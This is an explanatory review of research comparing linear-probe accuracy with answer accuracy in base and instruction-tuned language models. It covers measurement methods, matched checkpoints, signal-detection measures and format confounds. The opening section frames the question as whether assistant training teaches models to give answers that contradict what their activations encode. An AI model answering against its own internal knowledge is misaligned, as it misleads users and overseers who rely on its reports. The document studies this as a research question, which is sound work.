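# Probe accuracy and answer accuracy in base and instruction-tuned language models

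## What is compared, and why

A language model computes its answers using long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record while it runs. Researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to predict properties of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reviews work in which probes identify the right answer more accurately than the models' own answers do. The difference between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is called the probe-answer gap.

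The sentence "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false, because Bokaro is an Indian city. A probe might classify it as false while the same model, when a user asks whether the sentence is true or false, answers "True". Such a model has been trained in two phases. In pretraining it learned to predict text, which produced a base model. Post-training, or assistant training, then turned the base model into a system that follows instructions and holds a conversation, which developers release as an "instruct", "instruction-tuned" or "chat" model. One way to find out which phase caused the disagreement is to measure the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy in both the base model and its post-trained version.

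The result matters for judging a model's honesty because a wrong "True" can have two causes. A base model that already fails to use the information in its activations has learned incompletely. If the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy opened during assistant training, however, that would mean the training taught the model to give answers that contradict what its activations encode.

### How a transformer produces an answer

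Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that begins by splitting its input into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running sum. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

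$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}.$$

The attention update brings in information only from position $i$ and the positions before it. The feed-forward update works on position $i$ alone. The vector $x_i^{l}$ is the activation at that position and layer, and most of the probes discussed here take it as input. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). A prompt of forty tokens therefore yields 1,280 such vectors, or a little over five million numbers.

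To produce the next token, the model takes the activation at the last position after the last layer, $x_n^{L}$, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $t$ a score $z_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = x_n^{L} W_U, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

Longer answers come from repetition: the model samples a token, appends it to the text and computes the next distribution.

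For the Bokaro question, Laubrock used a prompt that presents the statement, asks for one word (True or False) and ends with "Answer:". The model's answer depends on the probabilities of those two words at the final colon. What the network computes at the words "Bokaro", "not" and "India" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to the colon and later layers convert it into a higher score for the right word. This conversion is the readout, the computation that turns what a model's activations represent into an answer. Information present in the activations can be lost or even reversed in the readout.

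### What a probe is

*Linear classifier probe* was the term that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced for a tool to study the role of individual layers in a network. For a true/false task the probe is a single weighted sum. It multiplies each number in an activation $x$ by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

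Training a probe does not change the language model. The researcher runs the model on a set of labelled statements, stores the activation at one chosen layer and position for each, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Laubrock fitted such probes by logistic regression, using the activation at the prompt's last position, two thirds of the way up the network. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a simpler method. They took the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones as the direction $w$.

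A probe with four thousand weights, trained on a few hundred statements, can fit almost any labelling, so only its performance on held-out items counts. The statement sets in Laubrock's study, which come from earlier work by Marks and Tegmark, each contain 748 pairs of one true and one false statement that differ in a single fact. Laubrock always kept both statements in a pair together, in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, training on one statement about Bokaro could have improved the probe's test score on the other because both contain the same name.

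Du and colleagues set a harder test by training the direction on one dataset, such as statements about the locations of cities, and applying it to others, such as statements about the sizes of numbers or the translation of Spanish words. Negated statements serve a similar purpose. A probe trained only on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" may have learned to detect whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the statement is true. "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is false even though the city and country belong together.

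Even a probe that passes these tests was trained on several hundred correct labels, which the model was not given when it answered the question. High probe performance shows that a simple rule can extract the information from the activations, but not that any later part of the network uses it.

### What each stage of assistant training optimises

The only objective of pretraining is to raise the probability of the next token in ordinary text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, legislation and calendar facts, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built by post-training the same model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.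 Both replies contain the right name, but a scorer who looked only for a short, clean answer would mark the base model's reply down. Answer formats raise the same problem.

Most post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training data are now prompts paired with model responses, but the loss is the familiar one from pretraining, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) sets out in its account of the OLMo 2 recipe. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, the training minimises

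$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the model improves by matching the example token by token. If the example answers are correct, imitation favours correct answers. Where they are wrong, imitation favours the error just as strongly. SFT also teaches the layout of a conversation, including the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

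Preference training comes next in many recipes and works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. Some developers use an AI judge to compare the responses. In every variant, training favours true answers only as far as the judge recognises and rewards them, so Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". For instance, a judge who thought that Bokaro was in China would prefer "True" as the answer to the example question, and training would push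 the model towards that answer.

The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judge with a program. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a procedure that rewards the model only if the program confirms that its response is correct. According to *OLMo-Detect*, this stage of OLMo 2's training used mathematics problems and instructions that a script can check the model has followed. It is the only stage that directly rewards correct answers, but it covered a narrow range of subjects that did not include geography.

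These objectives score the model's output, not its activations. Training on them adjusts weights inside the network, so any effect on the probe is a by-product. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which goes back to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, a model acquires its knowledge almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. If so, probes should perform about the same before and after alignment training, and only the answers should change.

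Lambert has some sympathy for the idea that light post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, but thinks it fails for heavier training. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics can learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. The amount of computing is also growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain the underlying model, and Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experimental run could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Findings from lightly tuned chat models of 2023 may well not apply to reasoning models of 2026.

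### Why two versions of one model

Comparing the gap between probe and answer accuracy in Llama's base model with the gap in Gemma's chat model, for example, would reveal little about assistant training, since the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and much else. Matched checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved before and after a training stage, hold those factors fixed. Because post-training starts from the base model's weights, the two versions also share a coordinate system, at least initially. Each layer in one has a direct counterpart in the other, with activation vectors of the same dimension, so a researcher can test a probe trained on one checkpoint on the other's activations.

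Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is a natural before-and-after comparison, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the training data, objectives and prompt layout all change between the two measurements. Some base models have also already been trained on assistant-style data, which some developers now mix into the last part of pretraining.

Developers most often release a base model and a final post-trained one. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models usually come in such pairs, though sometimes one of the two is missing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model. A pair allows measurements only before and after post-training, not at the stages in between. If SFT opened a ten-point gap and preference training closed it, comparing the two models would show no change.

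A few developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) says that such releases are scarce, with OLMo the notable exception, and that this scarcity has slowed progress on the related question of how post-training affects the match between human and model representations. More have since appeared. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public-sector model with a separate download for each post-training stage, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists more such series of checkpoints.

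| Model | Released checkpoints, in order of training |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | base → SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | base → SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | same base → SFT → DPO → RLVR |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | same base → RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base → SFT → RLVR → DPO → alignment with a published charter |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | base → SFT → RLVR → DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B, 70B and 405B | Llama 3.1 base → SFT → DPO → RLVR |
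| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B base → SFT → DPO |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B | base → final model |

Differences in how the models were trained help narrow down what changes the gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy. OLMo 3 has three lines that branch from one base model. One of them, RL-Zero, skips SFT, so a change that appears in that line cannot come from imitating example dialogues. Apertus was trained with RLVR before DPO, and OLMo with RLVR after DPO. If the gap changed at the DPO step in both families, the order of the steps would be unlikely to explain it.

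Some sets of base, SFT and instruct models look like successive stages of training but are not. Du and colleagues compared such a set for Llama 3.1 8B, but their SFT model is from Tülu 3 and their instruct model is Meta's, and each was trained separately from the same base. Comparing the base with either model is therefore a matched comparison, but comparing the SFT model with the instruct model is not, and a difference between those two need not come from preference training. Identifying the parent model also takes care. The developers of InternLM2 released two pretrained 7B models, one with additional pretraining, and *Coopshift* (2026) had to consult the model card to establish that the SFT version came from the one without it. Using the wrong parent would mistake effects of the additional pretraining for effects of post-training.

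Other series consist entirely of checkpoints from pretraining. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of intermediate checkpoints with OLMo 2, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks probe and answer accuracy across 24 to 32 saved steps of Pythia, an older family of base models. These series show when a gap between the two arose, before any assistant training.

### The three possible outcomes

Let $g$ be probe performance minus answer performance, measured on the same items and the same scale. Comparing the base and post-trained models can show three kinds of change.

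- **The gap widens.** The base model already has $g > 0$, and the post-trained model has a larger value. In the Bokaro example, the base model would already answer some false statements with "True" although the probe classifies them correctly, and its post-trained version would do so more often.
- **The gap narrows.** The base model has $g > 0$ and the post-trained model has a smaller value, perhaps zero. Assistant training would then have brought the answers closer to what the probe can extract.
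- **The gap first appears.** The base model's answers are about as good as the probe's, and $g$ rises above zero only after post-training.

If $g$ does not change after assistant training, pretraining produced the gap. Since $g$ is a difference, it can change because of probe accuracy or answer accuracy. The gap narrows when the answers improve, or when the answers stay poor and the probe gets worse.

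## How to define and measure the gap

Researchers use the phrase "probe accuracy" for three different tasks, and subtracting answer accuracy from it makes clear sense in only two of them.

A truth probe classifies a statement as true or false, as Laubrock's probe does with the statement about Bokaro. The model can do the same task by answering "True" or "False", so both accuracies use the same items and labels and have a chance level of 50%. A ranking probe scores several candidate answers to one question and is right when the correct candidate scores highest. The model can also rank the candidates, by the probability it assigns to each.

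A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. If a user asks which country Bokaro is in and the model answers "Nepal", the probe should output "wrong". It might manage that without any trace of "India" in the activations, for instance by detecting that the model has little information about Bokaro. Its accuracy measures how well it detects errors, which is a different skill from answering the question. (With true/false questions the difference disappears, since a wrong "True" implies "False".)

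Correctness probes are also hard to compare across checkpoints, because post-training changes the answers and therefore the labels. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave OLMo 2 7B prompts that listed pairs of words, added distracting text and then asked for the partner of one word. The base model made 194 errors in 400 trials and the SFT checkpoint made 58. A probe that output "right" every time would score 51.5% on the base model and 85.5% after SFT, a rise of 34 points without detecting a single error. At 90% answer accuracy the same constant guess scores 90%. (Ravulapalli and Chadha have not released all the data and code behind these counts, so other researchers cannot yet check them.)

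Measures that do not depend on how common errors are remove the advantage of the constant guess, but they do not correct for changes in the errors themselves. The 58 errors that remained after SFT may differ in kind from most of the original 194, and may be easier or harder for a probe to detect. Measuring probe accuracy only on items the model got wrong has the same weakness. Answer accuracy on those items is also zero by construction, so any probe that is ever right will show a gap. Truth probes and ranking probes avoid these problems if the researcher scores both checkpoints on the same fixed set of items, with labels that do not depend on the model's answers.

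### The gap at each checkpoint and its change

For a checkpoint $c$, let $P_c$ be the probe's accuracy and $A_c$ the accuracy of the model's answers. The gap and its change over post-training are

$$g_c = P_c - A_c,$$

$$\Delta g = g_{\text{post}} - g_{\text{base}} = (P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{base}}) - (A_{\text{post}} - A_{\text{base}}).$$

A negative $\Delta g$ means that the gap narrowed. These invented figures show the two ways in which that can happen:

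| Checkpoint | Probe accuracy | Answer accuracy | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85% | 65% | 20 points | |
| Post-trained, answers improve | 86% | 80% | 6 points | −14 points |
| Post-trained, probe gets worse | 71% | 65% | 6 points | −14 points |

In the middle row, post-training raised answer accuracy close to the probe's accuracy on the base model. In the bottom row, answer accuracy did not improve, and the gap shrank only because probe accuracy fell 14 points. A paper that reported only that "the gap fell from 20 points to 6" would be correct about both models, but readers could not tell which change had occurred. Papers therefore need to report both $P$ and $A$ for every checkpoint.

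The change $\Delta g$ combines four accuracies, each with its own sampling error. On 400 items, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 points. If the four errors in the middle-row comparison were independent, the standard error of $\Delta g$ would be about 4 points, so a change of 14 points would be distinguishable from sampling error but a change of 5 would not. Scoring all four accuracies on the same items usually reduces the standard error of $\Delta g$, because an unusually hard item lowers all four together.

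A gap is also a net figure, equal to the share of items on which the probe is right and the answer is wrong, minus the share on which the answer is right and the probe is wrong. The base model's 20-point gap could come from shares of 20% and 0%, or 30% and 10%. With shares of 30% and 10%, one would be right and the other wrong on 40% of the items, and the probe would be a much less convincing guide to what the model "really" represents.

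### What AUC and d′ add, and what they hide

The researcher sets a probe's decision threshold with labelled data, but the model has to answer without this help, so part of an accuracy gap can come from the model's bias towards one answer. Suppose a model answers "True" to 95% of true statements and 60% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 67.5%. A probe that outputs "true" for 76% of the true statements and 24% of the false ones separates true from false about as well as the model does, but its accuracy is 76%, which is 8.5 points higher.

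Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, makes this precise. It assumes that an observer says "yes" whenever some quantity of evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate $H$ is here the share of true statements that get the answer "True", and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of false statements that get it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimates of sensitivity $d'$ and of the criterion $c$, the position of the threshold:

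$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)],$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the model above, $d' = 1.645 - 0.253 = 1.39$ and $c = -0.95$, a strong leaning towards "True". For the probe, $d' = 1.41$ and $c = 0$. The whole gap in accuracy is a difference in threshold.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures separation without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe outputs a score directly. For the model, a researcher can use the difference between its scores for the words "True" and "False". If the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, then $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 1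 then corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

Neither measure shows the bias in the answers a user receives. If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 after every true statement and 0.8 after every false one, its AUC is 1, but it answers "True" every time and so is wrong on every false statement. AUC over a whole dataset also mixes comparisons within a question with comparisons between questions, and a score can be accurate for one kind of comparison and inaccurate for the other.

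The formula for $d'$ adds the assumption that changing the bias moves only the criterion. Laubrock tested this by asking models whether texts were AI-written and stating in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of them were. Stating the higher share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and the average shift over all 72 was 1.19. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 comparisons. The assumption holds roughly, but a difference of 0.14 in $d'$ between two checkpoints could come from the prompt alone.

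Rates of 0 or 1 are a practical difficulty because $z(0)$ and $z(1)$ are infinite. The usual correction replaces 0 with $0.5/n$ and 1 with $(n-0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applied it to people judging images of possible hazards. With this correction, a perfect probe has a $d'$ of 5.2 with 100 statements of each kind and 6.6 with 1,000, so large values of $d'$ are comparable only if the numbers of items match.

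Questions with several options need another conversion, because chance is 25% with four options and 50% with two. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) had models choose among four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the proportion correct to $d'$ with a standard integral. For $m$ options it is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

the probability that the evidence $x$ for the right option exceeds the evidence for each of the $m-1$ wrong ones, with $\phi$ the normal density.

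### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) base their definition of the gap on ranking. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one, and $K$ is the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. $K$ is close to an AUC computed within each question and then averaged. Different wordings of the right answer count as separate correct answers.

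One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, though BMW makes an engine called the B58. In 1,000 samples, Gemma 2 9B generated only one correct answer, "Volvo", so the researchers added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", by hand. Pairing each of these two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, so $K$, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was $3/8$. When the researchers instead showed the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct, the probability of a yes ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

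A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it can use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts, on this definition, if some internal method $T$ beats every external method $S$ by more than a margin $\Delta$ that rules out chance:

$$\overline{K}(T) > \max_{S}\,\overline{K}(S) + \Delta.$$

The maximum on the right makes the test suitably demanding. Without it, a researcher could produce a gap at will by comparing the probe with a single weak way of reading the answer. Nobody can try every external method, so Gekhman and colleagues took the best of three: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the verification question.

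They used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had a larger model from another family judge which were correct. When the samples did not include the reference answer, which happened for 64% of questions on average, they added it by hand. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 2,000 other questions, which shared no people, products or works with the test questions.

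The probe's $K$ exceeded the best external $K$ in all twelve combinations of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B, or 40% over the three. A $K$ of 0.70 against 0.50, for example, is a relative gap of 40% and an absolute gap of 20 points. Llama's gap was small mainly because it answered the verification question well, and it would have been much larger against the other two external methods. In a smaller run with 200 samples per question, Qwen3 32B had a relative gap of 12.5%.

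A large gap in ranking can come with only a small gap in answer accuracy. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answers. One reason for the small gain is that many correct answers never appeared among the samples, so the probe could not choose them. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it.

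All three main models were instruction-tuned. Gekhman and colleagues chose these versions because they are the ones people use, and ran no base models. Qwen3 32B can't be compared with its base model, which is unreleased. The 40% figure therefore establishes a gap after post-training, but not whether post-training contributed to it. Their definition would also work for comparing matched base and instruction-tuned checkpoints, provided both ranked the same candidate answers. If each ranked its own 1,000 samples, post-training would change both the model and the answers it had to rank.

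### One probe for the right option, another for the chosen one

Multiple-choice questions fix the possible answers in advance. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the activation at the last token of each question. The "knowledge probe" predicts the correct option, and the "prediction probe" predicts the option the model will choose, whether or not it is correct. The prediction probe often exceeded 90% accuracy. If both probes succeed, the activations contain both the correct answer and the answer the model will give, and the researcher can examine where the two differ.

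The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, where agreement is the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model pick the same option:

| Benchmark and model | Answer accuracy | Probe gain, in points | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Llama | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
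| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes), Llama | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Qwen | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), Llama | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |
| MMLU Social Sciences, Llama | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% |

A net gap can hide how often the probe and the model disagree, as the mathematics row shows. The probe beat Qwen by only 2.5 points, but the two chose different options on about 40% of the questions, so the probe must often have been wrong where the model was right. On ARC-Challenge the gain is equally small, but the two almost always agree. In conference slides on the same work, Park and colleagues report that the gap is larger on benchmarks where the two probes' directions are more geometrically misaligned, with a rank correlation of 0.976 over eight benchmarks.

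Park and colleagues suggest that the large gaps on bias and truthfulness come from the models' preference for definite answers. Many BBQ questions give too little information, so the right option is "undetermined". The model chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. But a probe trained on labelled BBQ questions can also learn how often "undetermined" is correct in that benchmark, and the model was not given this information. Some of the 29 points may therefore be a difference in criterion that $d'$ would remove. Both models were again instruction-tuned, so these results also do not show whether the gap existed before instruction tuning.

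### When the output scores already contain the answer

It is tempting to conclude from a high probe accuracy that the model lost the information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why that does not follow. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final activation, $S$ the scores that the model computes for the candidates, and $\hat Z$ the candidate with the highest score. Write $H(Z \mid R)$ for the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for an ideal observer who sees $R$. The model computes $S$ from $R$ and picks $\hat Z$ from $S$, and such steps can lose information about $Z$ but never add any. Hence

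$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z).$$

The information lost between activation and scores is $H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R)$. Comparing the probe with the model's answer covers both inequalities, so it cannot show which step lost the information.

Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, 0 and 1. The activation is simply the right answer, $R = Z$, and the two scores are $S = (0,\; Z - 2)$:

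| Correct answer | Activation | Score of answer 0 | Score of answer 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always chooses 0 and is right half the time, while a probe on the activation is right every time. But the second score also identifies the correct answer every time, because it is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when the answer is 1. The errors come from choosing the answer with the larger score, and an AUC computed from the difference between the scores would be 1.

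The remedy is to train a classifier on the output scores as well. If its accuracy is $B$, the gap splits into two parts:

$$P - A = (P - B) + (B - A).$$

The part $P - B$ is the accuracy the probe gains from the activations beyond what can be achieved from the scores, and $B - A$ is the accuracy that can be gained from the scores beyond the model's own choice. In the counterexample, these parts are 0 and 50 points. The inequality is guaranteed only for the final activation, from which the model computes the scores directly. Most truth probes use an earlier layer, after which attention can still bring in information from other positions.

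Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a version of this test on Pythia 1.4B, a base model, with six word pairs in each prompt. On the 193 test items that the fully trained model got wrong, a classifier on the final activation and one on the scores did about equally well. Their log losses, which penalise low probabilities for the right answer, differed by 0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This is weak evidence that no information was lost between the activation and the scores, because both classifiers were so inaccurate that they would probably have tied anyway. They had 20 training examples per class, and their accuracies were 14% and 18%, close to the one in six expected from guessing among the listed pairs.

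In one reported experiment, six models had to track the value of a variable through a Python program. On the items that a model got wrong, a probe recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate. But the probe did no better than the model's own scores for any of the six. There was therefore a gap between probe and answer, but no sign that the scores lacked the information.

### What else a probe might be detecting

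A further doubt is that the probe may owe its success to its training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed a test with random labels. Every occurrence of a word gets the same randomly chosen part of speech, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes as

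$$\text{selectivity} = P_{\text{real labels}} - P_{\text{random labels}}.$$

A control that shuffles labels has to preserve whatever shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict from intermediate states whether a model would reach the right answer. Such a probe could score well by detecting a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still beat the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

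Selectivity is awkward to compare between checkpoints because it assumes that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy also depends on the activations, since it dropped substantially when activations from an untrained network replaced those of the trained one. If post-training made individual words easier to recognise in the activations, selectivity would fall even though the probe still identified true statements just as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the best solution to a random-label task is pure memorisation, which makes the task an odd benchmark for language. Here too, it is safer to report both accuracies than their difference.

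Probes can also succeed by using information already in the text. To test for this, Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers on the words of each question and answer, without the model's internal activations. These classifiers fitted up to 99.9% of the training data but scored only 49% to 51% on balanced test data, where the probe scored 64%. So the training facts didn't help with the test questions, and the probe must have used something the network computed. An untrained network is a useful comparison for the same reason. In *Learning to Read Out*, a probe for which of two names completes a sentence reached 92.8% on Pythia 6.9B when the model's weights were still random, so a gap at that stage is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

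Even a signal that the network computed may track something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that correctness probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling associations with the subject of the question. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together, and this association can lead a model to say correctly that he worked in Chicago or incorrectly that he was born there. An error about an obscure person typically involves no such recall.

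Cheang and colleagues separated association-driven errors from errors made without recall by blocking attention from the subject's name and measuring how much the output distribution shifted. They classed an error as association-driven if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. On Llama 3 8B, probes distinguished correct answers from errors made without recall with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUC for association-driven errors was only 0.58 to 0.69. The pattern was the same on Mistral 7B.

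This result shows how a change in the mix of errors could change the AUC. Association-driven errors made up 16% of Llama's 8,787 errors. For a fixed set of scores, the AUC over a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the separate AUCs, so 0.69 for association-driven errors and 0.93 for the rest would give about 0.89 overall. If post-training taught the model to avoid most blind guesses and association-driven errors rose to half the total, the AUC would drop to 0.81 even if no activation changed. A truth probe avoids this problem because its labels are fixed. It could still respond to association, so negated statements such as the one about Bokaro are a good test.

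Finally, the probe may detect how hard the question is, which any capable model's activations would reveal. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another's activations, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. Gemma's activations were somewhat better for predicting Gemma's errors, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors.

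On about 80% of the factual questions, the models were both right or both wrong, so one model's correctness was a good proxy for another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions on which two models differed. On these, a model's own activations had a significant but modest advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, roughly 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect AUC. When they added the larger Qwen3 32B as an outside source, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of that distance, which implies AUCs of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage even on the questions where the models differed. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem may therefore reflect properties of the problem more than properties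 of the model.

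## How changed answer formats distort the comparison

Suppose a researcher gives a base model and its post-trained version the Bokaro question in the same words, ending with "Answer:". The base model has learned to continue documents, so it may leave the answer blank, as on a worksheet, or move on to the next question, as on a quiz page that prints its answers at the end. The post-trained model has learned to reply to a user, so it may begin with "This statement is incorrect, because". None of these continuations starts with "True" or "False", so a researcher who looks only for those two words could mark either model wrong even if it can work out the correct answer.

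Format affects answer accuracy more than probe accuracy, because the researcher fits the probe to labelled activations recorded in the experiment's format but does not fit the model to that format. An unsuitable format therefore usually lowers answer accuracy, leaves probe accuracy roughly unchanged and makes the gap between them look larger. Post-training will then seem to have narrowed the gap if the format is unsuitable for the base model, or widened it if the format is unsuitable for the post-trained model.

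### Completions, chat templates and examples

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* when testing which facts models have stored. Their first test gives the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a name or date and asks for the completion. This resembles pretraining, but they considered it ambiguous for post-trained models, which can continue the sentence plausibly without stating the fact. They added a second test that uses the same passage but replaces the last sentence with a direct question. They count a fact as stored if the model gets it right in more than half of its gradable responses on either test.

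Accepting success on either test removes much of the penalty for an unfamiliar format. It also gives the model two chances, so a comparison of checkpoints would have to run both tests on each checkpoint. The 13 models in the study do not include base and post-trained versions of the same model, and the results do not show how much a test using only completions would underrate a post-trained model.

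The chat template can put either model at a disadvantage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a 2026 paper, applied it to the base version of Qwen3 1.7B and got gibberish, because the base model could not interpret the template's special tokens. The paper therefore compared the base model on plain prompts with the post-trained model on chat prompts, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of training with that of the template. A researcher who used the chat template with such a base model would measure a very large gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy before post-training, and a spurious narrowing of that gap after it.

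A model's own template can also lower its accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics problems with the wording held fixed, and adding each model's own template lowered accuracy on all six. The "native" format is worth testing because users encounter it, but it may not be the format in which a model answers best.

Base models often need a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot examples) to produce the kind of answer the researcher wants. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tested its base models only with such examples, because the models could not solve some complex tasks without them. For the base version of Gemma 2 9B, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that three examples raised accuracy by 20 to 54 points, depending on the source of the questions. Even with the examples, at most 22%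 of its responses followed the numbered-step layout that the study needed and that the instruction-tuned version reliably produced. Without the examples, all those points would have looked like an effect of instruction tuning.

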